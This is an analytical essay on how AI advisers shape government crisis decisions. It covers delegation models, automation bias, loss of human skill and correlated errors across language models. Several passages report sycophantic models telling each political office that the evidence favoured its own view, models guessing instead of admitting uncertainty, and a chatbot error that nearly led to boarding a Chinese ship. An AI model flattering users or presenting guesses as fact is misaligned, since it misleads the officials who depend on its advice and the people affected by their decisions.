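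With a congruence of 0.8, the leader can expect about 89 points in calm conditions and 75 in the crisis, leaving aside the cost of her own effort. Without an adviser, she could expect 60 and 10. Even if congruence were only 0.3, the adviser would raise her expected result in the crisis to 34. Following the adviser is therefore her best choice, so real authority can pass to an adviser without anyone being lazy or gullible.

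A better adviser also gives the leader less reason to investigate. With a congruence of 0.8, a leader who does no checking can expect 40 points from an adviser who knows the facts half the time, so her own research could add up to 60. If the adviser knows the facts 90% of the time, the leader can expect 72 points, and research could add only 28. If her effort shrinks in proportion, E falls from 0.6 to 0.28 and the adviser's share rises from 20% to 65%. This effect appears when the leader must start her research before the recommendation arrives. In a second version of the model, she investigates only after receiving a recommendation, and the adviser's quality does not affect how hard she investigates.

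An AI adviser differs in two important ways from the human adviser in the model. The human adviser has interests of his own, such as a career, and works harder when the leader is less likely to overrule him. An AI system's "favourite" option comes from its training and from the instructions of whoever runs it, so congruence depends largely on those people. The human adviser also admits when he doesn't know, because a random choice might hurt him too, whereas language models often guess, as Kalai and colleagues explained. In the crisis example, a language model that always guessed would also make a recommendation in the 9% of cases where neither side knows the facts, and a leader who couldn't tell its guesses from informed advice would follow it 90% of the time.

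### Choosing the facts and the options

The leader's E in the formula also depends on whether she has her own way of learning the facts. If she relies entirely on an AI adviser's briefings, her E is close to zero even in calm conditions, and the adviser's share is close to 90%.

The options an adviser presents matter as much as the facts. Suppose an adviser considers ten ways to evacuate a flood zone and lists three. The official compares them carefully and picks one, so the minutes record the decision as the official's. But if the adviser chose the three without regard to the official's priorities, there is a 70% chance that the list left out the option the official would have liked best.

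Even a system that recommends nothing can steer attention. Knowledge at Wharton's *Should AI Nudge You or Tell You What to Do* distinguishes an "attention signal", which alerts a doctor that a patient is getting worse, from an "action signal", which names a diagnosis and a treatment. The alert leaves the doctor more to work out, but it still influences which patient the doctor sees next, and so which patients wait.

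In April 2025, the Trump administration announced tariffs that observers traced back to a simple formula, which may have come from a chatbot. AlgorithmWatch's *Could AI Chatbots influence a Government's Decisions?* reports that several chatbots gave the same formula when asked how to solve trade deficits, but concedes that the connection is unprovable. Their answers included warnings that the formula was extremely simplistic and carried many risks, so if officials did get it from a chatbot, they ignored the warnings.

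Karsten Wildberger, Germany's digital minister, told the newspaper Die Zeit that he often spends one or two hours a day using chatbots to structure his thoughts. He gives the chatbot his rough ideas, asks for an outline and two or three more ideas, thinks about the answer and tries again, usually four or five times. Arguing with a chatbot like this may well help a minister think more clearly, but the chatbot still supplies some of the ideas and the order in which he considers them. When AlgorithmWatch filed a freedom of information request for his prompts, the ministry replied that he had not used chatbots in his function as minister, so outsiders can't trace their influence on his decisions.

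Some of the ways a model selects and weighs evidence are hard to guess. AlgorithmWatch asked language models to rate the same argument for nuclear power and changed only its source. In one comparison, the argument scored 0.78 out of 1 when it was attributed to a university's economic institute and 0.58 when it was attributed to the Swiss Energy Foundation, which has long opposed nuclear power. In the model's assessment, it was implausible that the foundation would make this argument.

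Many people would do the opposite and take an argument more seriously if it had convinced a long-standing opponent. In a crisis, if an intelligence service that usually plays down a threat suddenly warns of an attack, a leader should probably read that report first, but a system with this tendency might place it near the bottom of the briefing. The tests were small, and the researchers did not try to measure how common the pattern is.

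The people who run an AI adviser may also gain from what it leaves out. In Aghion and Tirole's model, an adviser can pass on information that makes the leader's own research easier. If their aims differ widely and the adviser expects to learn the facts anyway, he does better by withholding that information, because a well-informed leader would overrule him. A language model doesn't necessarily have this motive, but an agency that owns one might.

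Chivvis and Kavanagh (2024), in *How AI Might Affect Decisionmaking in a National Security Crisis*, describe a milder version that requires no bad intent. They worked through a hypothetical Chinese blockade of Taiwan with technology and regional experts, and concluded that an AI adviser would tend to reflect the assumptions of the agency that built it. The agencies with the most money would probably build the best systems. In Washington that could mean the Department of Defense, which would then have even more influence over decisions.

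### Automation bias and the weight of advice

A leader who receives good information can still rely too much on the machine. This tendency, called automation bias, leads to two kinds of error. An emergency manager might send buses to a shelter that the system wrongly lists as open, or might overlook a rising river and fail to act because the system raised no alarm.

Psychologists often measure reliance with the "weight of advice". They ask people for an estimate, show them some advice and let them revise their answer. The weight is

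(final estimate − initial estimate) / (advice − initial estimate).

Suppose an official expects 10,000 people to refuse to evacuate. An AI adviser estimates 30,000, and the official settles on 25,000. The two estimates differed by 20,000 and the official moved 15,000 towards the adviser's, so the weight given to the advice is 0.75. The weight ranges from 0, when the official ignores the advice, to 1, when the official adopts it completely.

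If the AI's estimates are much better than the official's, even a weight as high as 0.75 may be too low. Bias begins when people give advice more weight than its accuracy justifies. The measure also requires an initial estimate, so researchers cannot calculate a weight for an official who reads the AI's briefing before thinking about the question, however strongly the briefing influences the decision.

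In *Taking Advice from ChatGPT* (Zhang, 2023), 118 students answered 2,828 multiple-choice questions in 25 subjects, then revised their answers after advice from a GPT model. Labelling the adviser an "AI chatbot" or a human "expert" made no significant difference, nor did including a written justification. The students did not give significantly more weight to correct advice than to wrong advice. The study used exam questions and an early model, but telling good advice from bad is likely to be harder in a crisis.

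UC Merced's *Study: People Facing Life-or-Death Choice Put Too Much Trust in AI* describes a simulation in which people decided whether a drone should fire a missile. Advice from robots swayed their judgement, even though it was random and the researchers had warned that the robots had limited abilities and could be wrong. Klingbeil, Grützner and Schreck (2024) found that people in uncertain situations followed AI advice too readily, even when it conflicted with the available information or their own judgement, and that this often harmed other people as well as themselves.

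Newer evidence shows that the same people can rely on a machine too much in some cases and too little in others. In *AI-augmented decision-making in face matching*, one group saw the AI's answer only if it contradicted the answer they had already given. For every 100 cases in which the AI was wrong, participants were right at first in about 74, then kept the right answer in 62 and gave it up in 12. But when the AI was right and contradicted them, they stuck to their own wrong answer 41% of the time. This group followed the AI less than people who received its advice in other ways, but did not perform significantly differently overall.

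Other studies found that people resist good advice. University of Milano-Bicocca's *AI gives us access to plenty of advice* (2026) reports a study in which people used high-quality advice less than they could have. In an experiment in *Beliefs about accuracy shape confidence attributions to humans and artificial agents*, participants judged images and then received advice from another person or an algorithm. When the advice contradicted them, they changed their minds only 30% of the time.

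This is a serious objection to the idea that people simply let machines decide for them. But participants in the image experiment changed their minds more often when the task was harder, and crisis decisions are hard. Ignoring the adviser also does not restore useful control to the leader, who in the crisis example would still know the facts only 10% of the time after rejecting all advice.

Machine advice could also reach people who distrust it through their staff. The American Marketing Association's *When Consumers Prefer Human Advice over AI and What Policymakers Should Know*, a review of many experiments, reports that people strongly prefer human advice when they have to act on it, but consider AI advice equally valid when they only evaluate it. A minister who must order an evacuation may therefore want to hear from a person. But the aide who drafts the memo is closer to someone who only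 evaluates advice, and may see no reason to avoid the AI's answer. The minister would then receive that answer under the aide's name.

Most of these studies used students, consumers or other members of the public, and few participants had to defend their decisions afterwards. Experienced officials might be more careful, or they might just have less time to check the advice. Experiments have also not settled whether a crisis makes people rely more on a machine than on a person giving the same advice.

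### When there is no time to check

Aghion and Tirole list urgency among the things that give a subordinate real authority, because it leaves the superior little time to investigate. They also point out that superiors who get involved late usually have to approve what they are given. This happens to company directors who take no interest until the annual report, and to outside examiners who first look at a thesis when they receive it for examination.

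The same thing can happen to crisis officials. Suppose they have six hours to decide and need five to form their own view. They can compare that view with the AI's recommendation if they start at once. But if they wait two hours for the AI's briefing, they will not have time to form one, and will have to accept or reject the recommendation without knowing whether it is right. An AI's first answer usually arrives within minutes, so waiting for it feels harmless, but officials may then spend the next few hours improving the AI's plan instead of making their own.

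AI can also use up leaders' time by producing too much to read. Slovic and Lin (2026), in *AI doesn't need 'superintelligence' or evil intent to start a nuclear war*, warn that current systems could overwhelm leaders with information, amplify blind spots in human thinking and speed up escalation. An overloaded leader learns fewer facts even though more are available, so E falls.

The Taiwan exercise gives some reason to think that decision-makers would not simply defer to an AI adviser. When Chivvis and Kavanagh offered the experts an imaginary AI assistant that proposed military options, the experts wanted to know how it worked, why it recommended those options, and how its advice compared with that of the human experts in the room. Fake videos and doubts about how China was using AI would have slowed them further, because they would have had to work out which information was genuine and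 whether a person or a machine was behind China's actions.

That delay could make a country lose the initiative, but it would also protect the leaders' control over the decision. However, this was a tabletop exercise, so the experts could ask extra questions without putting lives at risk. They were also using the assistant for the first time. People who had used it every day for two years would probably ask fewer questions, either because they understood it well or because they had stopped thinking to ask.

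The same group saw how an AI adviser could discourage dissent. One expert compared it to having Henry Kissinger, the formidable American secretary of state, at the table. If everyone thinks the system knows best, an analyst with a different view may keep quiet, especially when time is short. Chivvis and Kavanagh also think a well-designed system could break up groupthink by proposing unusual options and challenging the favourite one. The effect probably depends on whether the leader asks the AI for the answer or for objections.

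### Losing the skill to disagree

Lack of practice can lower E for much longer than urgency does, for years instead of a few days. Brittain-Hale and Soldaat (2026) make this argument about military commanders in *AI, Automation Bias, And The Defence Of Clausewitzian Command Judgement*. They draw on Carl von Clausewitz, the nineteenth-century Prussian theorist of war, who used the term *coup d'œil* for a commander's ability to grasp a whole situation quickly. In their view, commanders develop this ability through practice and keep it through experience, but gradually lose it when they work with AI because they defer to the machine instead of judging for themselves.

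An analyst who used to write 200 assessments a year, but now writes only the ten that the AI cannot handle, would need 20 years to get what used to be one year's practice. Those ten are also likely to be the hardest, so a beginner would face them without having learned on easier ones.

Still, this argument does not rest on measurements. Reviewing an AI's work gives people some practice, and a system that can generate realistic exercises could give commanders more experience of rare crises than they ever had before. The decline of targeting as a military career, which Shanahan described, began well before AI advisers arrived. Skill may therefore depend less on whether an organisation uses AI than on whether it still employs people to do some of the work themselves.

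An organisation might not notice for a long time that its staff can no longer judge the AI's advice. As long as the advice is good, they will approve the same recommendations as staff who can judge it. The difference appears only when the advice is wrong or the system is unavailable.

### Too costly to switch off

The most developed argument that advisory AI ends up making the decisions comes from research on financial regulation. In *On the use of artificial intelligence in financial regulations*, Danielsson and Uthemann (2023) divide regulators' work into two parts. Routine supervision, such as detecting fraud and checking how banks manage risk, produces plenty of data and follows fairly stable rules, and mistakes have minor consequences. Preventing and resolving financial crises is much harder for a machine because crises are rare and each differs in its details. A typical member of the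 OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, has a systemic crisis in only one year out of 43.

Even if an authority intends to use AI cautiously and only for advice, Danielsson and Uthemann expect that, through a series of small steps, "AI becomes the decision-maker whether we want it or not." Managers welcome the AI because it does routine work as well as the staff at a much lower cost. People review its advice at first, but come to accept it after many correct suggestions. Its success on simple tasks then persuades the authority to give it harder ones. Eventually the authority relies on the AI for advice and may have no alternative to accepting what it recommends.

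Extending trust from simple tasks to hard ones is risky, because a good record on routine work is little evidence of how the system will perform in a crisis. If a crisis came after 42 quiet years, the authority would have decades of trust in the system and perhaps few people who remembered how to work without it.

The right to switch off an AI adviser might not help much if switching it off would itself do harm. In a variant of Aghion and Tirole's model, a leader lets someone else decide but can take back control, as a legislature can by impeaching a president. Taking back control does some harm, so the leader will do it only if they expect leaving things alone to do more. Suppose that running an emergency agency without its AI adviser would do 50 units of harm. The agency will then put up with bad advice that does 30 units of harm. If it later dismisses the people who could do the work by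 hand, the harm from switching off might rise to 200 units, and the agency would also put up with advice that does 150, even though its formal right to switch the system off hadn't changed.

Competition also pushes leaders to use AI advisers. An article in Lawfare argues that US presidents will eventually use an AI model, because a president who refused would fall behind company bosses and even their own subordinates. A leader who rejected AI advice might still depend on it indirectly, because the staff who brief the leader would be using it.

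Danielsson and Uthemann's own account of past financial crises gives some reason to doubt their forecast. In the worst crises, they write, government ministers usually take charge and bring together regulators, banks and judges who seldom share information. These people contribute knowledge that nobody had written down, and sometimes find a new solution, as Sweden did in 1992 when it separated its failing banks' bad assets from the good ones. An AI adviser might lose influence in such a meeting. But the ministers would still need to know which banks were about to fail, and if only the AI could identify those banks in time, it would strongly influence the agenda.

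Governments have also shown that they can drop an AI product quickly. In the summer of 2025, the British government's own chatbot, Redbox, had more than 6,000 users who sent 30,000 messages a week. By October the government was winding it down, partly because many departments could use Microsoft's Copilot Chat for free, according to AlgorithmWatch. This is good evidence against dependence on one supplier, but weaker evidence against dependence on AI, since the officials had another chatbot to move to and were not in a crisis. The American military went on using Claude for a time after the government banned it.

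### When the leader controls the adviser

A leader can also control an AI adviser without meaning to, because language models tend to agree with their users, a tendency known as sycophancy. In *What Happens When AI Is the President’s Advisor?*, the political scientist Yarhi-Milo (2026) warns that AI may amplify leaders' biases and present their own assumptions back to them "with the authority of objective analysis". A human flatterer can do this too, but people are more likely to suspect a human than a machine of having a motive, such as wanting a promotion.

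AlgorithmWatch tested this with the kind of request a civil servant might make. The researchers gave a language model two emails about regulating AI, one from the office of a centre-left German politician who favoured strong rules and one from the office of a centre-right politician who worried about the burden on companies. In both emails, the office asked what the evidence most strongly supported and stressed the need to acknowledge uncertainty. The model's reply to the centre-left office was that the evidence favoured strong regulation, while its reply to the centre-right office was that the evidence favoured caution. Both replies gave "medium" as the level of confidence.

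The two emails differed in the worries they expressed as well as in the politician's name, so the test does not show which of these changed the answer. Either way, the conclusion about the evidence followed the reader's views. The effect did not appear every time, and the model sometimes pointed out that the question invited a particular answer. But an official who received only one of the replies could not have noticed the problem, and checking each fact in it might not have helped, because a reply can be entirely true and still leave out facts that favour the other side.

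An official who relies on a sycophantic adviser can appear more influenced by it than they are. Suppose again that an official expects 10,000 people to refuse to evacuate, and that an honest analysis would say 30,000. A sycophantic adviser says 12,000, and the official accepts it. The weight of advice is 1, the highest possible score for following an adviser. Yet the official's estimate has moved only a tenth of the way to 30,000, and the official is now more confident in that estimate.

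Flattery can also weaken the other checks on an AI adviser. In Aghion and Tirole's model, a leader investigates less when she believes the adviser shares her aims. An adviser that always agrees with her will seem to share them completely. She therefore stops looking for other information and is less likely to catch mistakes unrelated to her own views, such as an invented figure for a shelter's capacity.

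*Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo et al., 2026) defines control as the ability to set plausible goals and reliably achieve them. By this definition, people can lose control without any AI gaining it, as can happen when a leader relies on a sycophantic adviser. Suppose a mayor wants everyone out of the flood zone, and the adviser keeps confirming that the evacuation plan will work. The mayor still makes every decision, but if the plan is bad, people will be in the flood zone when the water arrives, and neither the mayor nor the adviser will have controlled the outcome.

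## How does one system's error spread, and would several systems be safer?

A flawed plan from a sycophantic adviser might endanger one town, but an error can do more damage once it spreads beyond the office where it began, because the people who receive it may not know that an AI system produced it. In the spring of 2026, an error of this kind nearly led American troops to board a Chinese ship.

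### The Chinese ship

During the war with Iran, an intelligence report circulated in the American military with the false claim that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying components of a nuclear weapons programme. Lillis and Cohen (2026) first reported the episode for CNN on 18 September, in *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*, citing four unnamed people familiar with it.

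Schuler (2026) reports in *AI Error Nearly Triggered U.S. Intercept of Chinese Ship, CNN Reports* that an analyst at Special Operations Command asked an AI chatbot about intelligence related to a Chinese ship's cargo manifest. The chatbot drew on both public information and classified signals intelligence (intercepted communications), and it got the cargo wrong. The analyst had AI write up this answer in the usual format for intelligence reports, and the result went out across the military.

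Commanders treated the report as accurate and prepared to intercept the ship. Military aircraft were in the air and armed personnel were getting ready to board when officials looked more closely at the underlying intelligence, found the chatbot's mistake and called off the operation. One of CNN's sources said the report was "entirely false" and "almost started a war".

CNN could not find out what the ship was really carrying, or whether the chatbot was a commercial product or a government system, according to Feng (2026) in *False AI-generated US intelligence highlights urgent need for China-US cooperation*, an article in the Chinese newspaper Global Times. The Pentagon did not respond to CNN's questions. IANS's *Senators seek probe of US military AI failures* (2026) reports that three senior Democratic senators have asked for inspectors general to investigate both this incident and the Minab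 strike.

The American military was already using more than one AI system, so the incident is not a clear warning against relying on a single one. The Jerusalem Post's *US nearly launches military operation over AI-generated information* reports that, according to officials who spoke to CNN, different parts of the government use different tools under different orders and safety standards. They had no common standard for verifying the tools' output. The Maritime Executive's *AI Mistake Nearly Led U.S. Military to Board a Chinese Ship* reports that CNN's sources also said similar errors had happened before.

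A single system might have made a shared check easier, for instance by marking every sentence that came from a chatbot. But if it had misread the manifest, it might have given every analyst who asked the same wrong answer.

A common standard also needs people to enforce it. *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions* (Oliverio, 2026) reports that the office charged since 2022 with overseeing the military's responsible use of AI had filled only three of its ten posts by February 2026, shortly before the incident.

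### How an error gains support

The error became harder to see at each step. The chatbot's answer about the cargo list was a guess, and a colleague who saw it on the analyst's screen might have asked what it was based on. After the second use of AI, the guess was formatted like any other intelligence report, so its readers had no obvious reason to ask.

An error becomes even more convincing when several agencies repeat it. Suppose a faulty sensor indicates a breach in a levee, the embankment that protects a town from a river. The fire service, the police and the health ministry each consult an AI adviser, and all three advisers report a breach. Before these reports, an official thought the chance of a breach was 1%. Each adviser reports a breach 90% of the time when there is one, and 10% of the time when there isn't.

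One adviser's report of a breach should raise the official's estimate of its probability from 1% to about 8%. Three independent reports would raise it to 88%. But if all three advisers repeat the reading from the same sensor, the probability is still 8%. An official who doesn't know about the shared sensor will put it at 88% and may evacuate a town that is in no danger.

The error can also come back as new evidence. The police record the breach in a shared incident log. An hour later, the fire service's adviser searches the log, treats the police entry as a separate report and rates a breach as more likely. The fire service's next briefing also goes into the log, where the police's adviser will find it. The log now contains several reports of a breach, although nobody has checked the levee.

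People created such loops long before AI. Soviet intelligence officers, for example, sent headquarters the alarming reports it had asked for, even though they did not believe them. An AI adviser that searches documents automatically could complete the same kind of loop in minutes. CNN's account of the ship incident does not mention such a loop. But if a second analyst had asked a chatbot about the ship after the report went out, the chatbot could have found the report and used it as a source.

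To prevent this, a system has to record where each claim came from. An adviser that could trace all the log entries back to one sensor would count that sensor once. People also need this record to make corrections. An engineer who finds the levee intact can fix the log entry, but someone also has to reach everyone who received a briefing based on it.

### Outages, corrupted data and attacks

If every agency depends on one system, an outage leaves them all without advice at once. Agencies will at least notice an outage, and a spare system protects very well against it. If three systems are each unavailable 1% of the time for unrelated reasons, all three will be unavailable at the same time only one-millionth of the time. This protection disappears if they run in the same data centre or need the same internet connection.

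Corrupted data is a harder problem because the system keeps working. In *AI and Human-Machine Teaming in Civil Emergencies*, Scotti di Uccio, who runs a Belgian security engineering firm, warns that false alarms, tampered sensor readings and misinformation on social media could lead an AI system to prioritise threats that don't exist or ignore real ones. Scotti di Uccio proposes replacing one central system with several specialised AIs, such as one to monitor transport, another to forecast the weather and another to scan communication networks. If an attacker compromised one, the others could keep working.

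Using separate systems for tasks such as weather and transport protects an emergency service from losing everything at once, but it offers less protection against a wrong answer. If the transport system classifies a closed road as open, the weather system can't detect the error. A second system would have to determine whether the road is open using different evidence.

During an outage, one working system is enough. Errors are harder to handle, because someone has to decide which system is right when two disagree, and both may be wrong even when they agree.

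### What three advisers are worth

Suppose three advisers answer the same yes-or-no question and each is wrong 10% of the time. If their errors are independent, all three will be wrong in an average of 1 in 1,000 cases (0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1).

Now suppose that 30% of each adviser's errors come from a cause they all share, such as a false entry in a database. The shared cause misleads all three in 3% of cases. Their remaining errors are independent and coincide in only about 0.04% of cases. All three are therefore wrong in about 3% of cases, 30 times as often as before.

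| | Independent errors | 30% of errors from a shared cause |
|---|---|---|
| One adviser is wrong | 10% | 10% |
| The majority of three is wrong | 2.8% | 4.4% |
| All three are wrong | 0.1% | 3.0% |
| All three agree, but on the wrong answer, as a share of all agreements | 1 in 730 | 1 in 27 |

A majority vote still cuts the error rate from 10% to 4.4%. But adding more advisers cannot bring it below 3%, because the shared cause misleads the new advisers too. The change in the last row may be the most dangerous, because officials who think the advisers are independent will treat a unanimous answer as almost certain, even though one in 27 unanimous answers is wrong.

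The 30% is only an assumption. Whether several AI advisers are much safer than one depends on how much of their error they share. Researchers have studied a similar problem in software for 40 years.

### Programs that failed together

Engineers once hoped to make software safer through N-version programming, in which separate teams write versions of the same program and the versions vote. This works very well if the versions fail independently. Knight and Leveson's *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* reported the first large test of that assumption in 1986.

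Knight and Leveson asked students at two American universities to write a program for a simple anti-missile system. The program had to decide from radar reflections whether to launch an interceptor. The students worked from the same specification, and Knight and Leveson told them not to discuss the project with one another. The resulting 27 programs then went through a million random tests.

Every program gave correct results in more than 99% of tests, and six never failed. Yet the programs failed together far more often than independent programs would have. In some tests, eight of the 27 failed. If their failures had been independent, the chance of that happening in a million tests would have been less than one in 5,000, even if every program had failed in 1% of tests.

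The students could make the same mistakes without communicating because some parts of the problem were harder than others. When Knight and Leveson asked which parts had caused the most difficulty, the answers were surprisingly similar. Shared errors can therefore come from the problem itself. A crisis with a misleading feature, such as an exercise that looks like preparation for war, could lead several advisers to the same error even if they had nothing else in common.

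Supporters of N-version programming attacked the experiment. In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson accused them of misrepresenting it. A recent experiment with AI had a similar result. In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) gave the same specification to AI coding agents, using 23 models and three programming languages. Of the 69 attempts, 48 produced a program good enough for the main test.

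If the 48 programs had failed independently, two or more would have failed on the same input in about 115 of a million tests. This happened in 429. Many of the faulty programs contained the same geometrical mistake. To check whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size, they calculated the circle that passes through all three, but a smaller circle can sometimes contain them. The mistake appeared in programs written by different companies' models and in different languages.

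Majority voting still helped. A single program failed 387 times on average, while a group of three failed 131 times. No group of three failed more than 419 times, while the worst single program failed 10,469 times. That program accounted for over half of all individual failures, so much of the benefit came from outvoting it. Three advisers may protect an official quite well from one terrible adviser, but much less well from a mistake that most of them make.

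Safety engineers also use a second program to detect errors and trigger a safe state. Knight and Leveson describe a Swedish railway system in which two programs controlled the signals around Gothenburg. If their results differed, the signals turned red. Nobody had to know which program was right, because stopping the trains was safe. In a crisis, there is often no safe state to fall back on. If two advisers give conflicting predictions about whether a dam will fail, leaving everyone at home while engineers investigate could be the most dangerous choice.

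Officials also cannot easily test whether their advisers are independent. In *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, Butler and Finelli of NASA argued that experiments cannot justify the assumption of independence for software that must almost never fail. To confirm that its three advisers all fail together only once in 1,000 crises, a government would need to observe thousands of crises. It can run simulations, but then it has to assume that the advisers' errors in simulations resemble those in real crises.

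### Do language models make the same mistakes?

Researchers can at least measure how often language models share errors on ordinary questions. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared the answers of more than 350 models. They looked only at questions that both models in a pair got wrong, because two good models will agree on many correct answers.

When two models both answered a question wrong, they often chose the same wrong answer. Among 71 models tested on one collection of multiple-choice questions, this happened 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had chosen randomly among the wrong answers. Among 349 models tested on another collection, which usually had more options per question, it happened 42% of the time, compared with 13% for random choices.

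Models from the same developer agreed more often on wrong answers, but the difference was small, about 2 percentage points in the first collection. Accuracy mattered more. Two models that were each one standard deviation above average in accuracy agreed about 13 points more often than two average ones. A ministry that buys the best model from each of three companies could therefore end up with three advisers that make much the same mistakes.

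Two models with different developers' names can still make the same errors. When a model from Google and one from a company called Writer both got a question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer more than 99% of the time. Kim and colleagues knew of no publicly stated connection between them.

Shared errors also make one AI less reliable as a check on another. When Kim and colleagues used one model to mark the answers of others, it overestimated the accuracy of weaker models because it marked their wrong answers as correct whenever it would have given the same ones. The overestimate was especially large for models from its own developer. If the analyst in the ship incident had asked a second chatbot to review the first one's conclusion, its agreement would have been only weak evidence that the conclusion was right.

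Newer results are no more encouraging. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that when models got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average. A majority vote among 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. For 98.4% of the questions, at least one model had the correct answer, but the majority vote did not always match it.

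This result is compatible with Ron and colleagues' finding that voting worked, because they compared the vote with an average program, whereas the Colombian study compared it with the best model. In Ron and colleagues' experiment too, no vote could have beaten the best individual programs, which never failed. Voting is useful to people who can't tell which adviser is best, and officials in an unfamiliar crisis often can't.

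Numerical estimates are closer to what a crisis manager needs than answers to multiple-choice questions. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) tested 15 small models on rough numerical estimates. The models tended to be wrong on the same questions and in the same direction, with a correlation of about 0.65 after allowing for extreme cases. A correlation of 0 would mean that the models' errors were unrelated, and 1 that they rose and fell together exactly. Mistakes in the answer key could have caused some of this correlation, but removing the suspect questions made little difference.

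A standard formula gives a rough idea of what such a correlation means. If *n* advisers make errors of similar size and the correlation between any two is *r*, their average is as good as the average of

*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*)

independent advisers. With a correlation of 0.65, three advisers are worth about 1.3 independent ones, and 15 are worth about 1.5. However many more a government bought, it would never reach 1.6.

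Asking one model repeatedly helps even less. In the same experiment, combining 30 answers from one model brought almost no improvement. Averaging removed the random variation between answers, but the model's typical answer to each question was itself wrong. Repeating a question can expose unstable advice, but not a mistake that the model makes every time.

None of these studies tested advice in a crisis. Exam questions have one correct answer, but two advisers can recommend different evacuation routes and both be right. Shared errors could be rarer in open-ended advice, or more common because the models learned about crises from the same few famous cases.

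### What makes advisers differ?

A government that wants an independent second opinion can vary the developer, the data, the instructions or the people involved. Changing the developer is easiest, but *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026), a paper on AI-written software, calls vendor labels weak evidence of independence. Different developers train their models on overlapping public text, sometimes derive them from the same earlier models, and test them on the same benchmarks.

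The choice of models still matters. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* reports that an earlier study by Nogueira and colleagues found that combining models made their failures less correlated. Reliability improved less than half as much as it would have if the failures had been independent, and the improvement depended much more on which models the researchers combined than on how they worded the prompts. How to choose the models well is less clear. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) selected groups of models for their diversity, but the models in these groups gave the same wrong answer only slightly less often than those in other groups of similar ability, and the difference could have been due to chance.

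The data that AI advisers receive during a crisis may matter more than their training. If three unrelated AI systems had consulted the American target database before the Minab strike, all three would have found the school listed as a naval facility. In *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, Albergotti (2026) reports that former military officials and people familiar with the bombing campaign blamed humans for the strike, not AI. If they are right, a recent satellite image might have helped, but a different model would not have.

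Giving AI advisers different instructions does little to remove their shared factual errors if they all use the same model. The UAE may have built its Cabinet's 32 advisers this way. When officials check a fact, answers from many such advisers may be no better evidence than an answer from one.

Giving one model different instructions can still help by making people think harder. In the randomised trials in *Biased AI Improves Human Decision-Making But Reduces Trust*, 2,500 participants evaluated information with help from versions of OpenAI's GPT-4o that had different political leanings. People with a partisan assistant performed better, engaged more and showed less bias than people with a neutral one. The benefit was larger when the assistant's views opposed their own.

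Participants did not recognise this benefit. They trusted the biased assistants too little and gave the neutral ones too much credit. But when they worked with two assistants whose biases lay on either side of their own views, their sense of how well the AI helped matched how well it actually did.

All the assistants in these trials ran on the same model, so they presumably made many of the same factual errors. The improvement probably came from the participants, who had more reason to question what they read. This gives some support to an AI version of multiple advocacy, in which opposing advisers argue in front of the leader. However, the participants were judging information rather than ordering evacuations, and officials might abandon an adviser they distrust before they benefit from it.

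People can provide an independent check that another model often can't, because they can go and look. A harbour official who saw the cargo being loaded would have been more useful than ten more chatbots reading the same manifest. The officials who stopped the boarding went back to the underlying intelligence instead of asking for another opinion on the finished report. Tian Feng, a Chinese AI analyst quoted by Feng in the Global Times, recommends the traditional practice of checking information against several sources.

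Staff provide this independence only if they form their own view first, so an analyst should write one down before reading the machine's.

### What plurality costs

Consulting several advisers takes longer than consulting one. In the dam example with half the roads closed, the evacuation had only two hours to spare when people outside the flood zone stayed home. If officials spend three hours comparing plans, the water will arrive before the last residents have left, even if they choose an excellent plan. AI systems can produce their advice at the same time, so most of the delay will come from people trying to understand why the systems disagree.

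Agencies that follow different advisers may also get in each other's way. The police might close a bridge to protect it from an attack while the transport authority sends buses across it. Even if both plans were sensible, people would be stranded. Agencies can avoid this by agreeing on one plan after hearing several assessments, but someone needs the authority to choose it.

When systems are separate, a warning may not reach the people who need it. In Minab, an analyst's note about the school never reached the target database. A government that keeps its AI advisers apart to prevent them from copying one another's errors also makes it harder for them to share important findings. It could let them share raw observations, such as photographs and sensor readings, but share conclusions only after each has finished its own assessment.

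Having several independent advisers helps a careful leader, but it also makes it easier for a leader to misuse them by picking the answer they like. Suppose a president wants to hear that an air strike is safe when it isn't, and each adviser has a 10% chance of wrongly calling it safe. The chance that at least one adviser gives the president that answer is 10% with one adviser, 27% with three independent advisers, and 41% with five.

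Officials can limit this by deciding before a crisis how they will treat disagreement. The best rule depends on which mistake would be worse. If three advisers are each wrong 10% of the time, whether or not there is a threat, and 30% of their errors have a shared cause, the rules compare as follows:

| Rule | False alarms when there is no threat | Real threats missed |
|---|---|---|
| Act if any adviser warns of a threat | 23% | 3% |
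| Act if at least two warn | 4% | 4% |
| Act only if all three warn | 3% | 23% |

A government might require all three advisers to agree before it boards a foreign warship or merchant vessel, because a false alarm could start a war. It would then let almost a quarter of the real shipments through, unless it could keep following the ships while it looked for better evidence. It might act on a flood warning from any one adviser, since an unnecessary evacuation usually does less harm than a missed flood. But residents who have left home for nothing several times may ignore the next warning.

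## Who could misuse control of the system?

Rules for handling disagreement protect officials only if nobody tampers with the advice or restricts who may see it. The company that built an AI adviser, the leader who uses it, or an outsider who breaks in might do either. The system could also pursue aims that none of them chose. The evidence on these dangers is very uneven. Court records document a long fight between one developer and the American government, while a coup carried out with AI is still a forecast.

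### The developer

A developer shapes a model before delivering it and can attach conditions to its use. After delivery, the developer's power depends on where the model runs, as the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) explains in the case of Anthropic's Claude. In the commercial version, Anthropic's safeguards can detect activity the company considers harmful and sometimes intervene. In Claude Gov, the version for national security users, the safeguard only records risk scores, which Anthropic cannot see. Once the model is on the military's systems, the company cannot access it, alter it or shut it down. A town that used the commercial service would therefore be much more exposed to its supplier's control than the Pentagon was.

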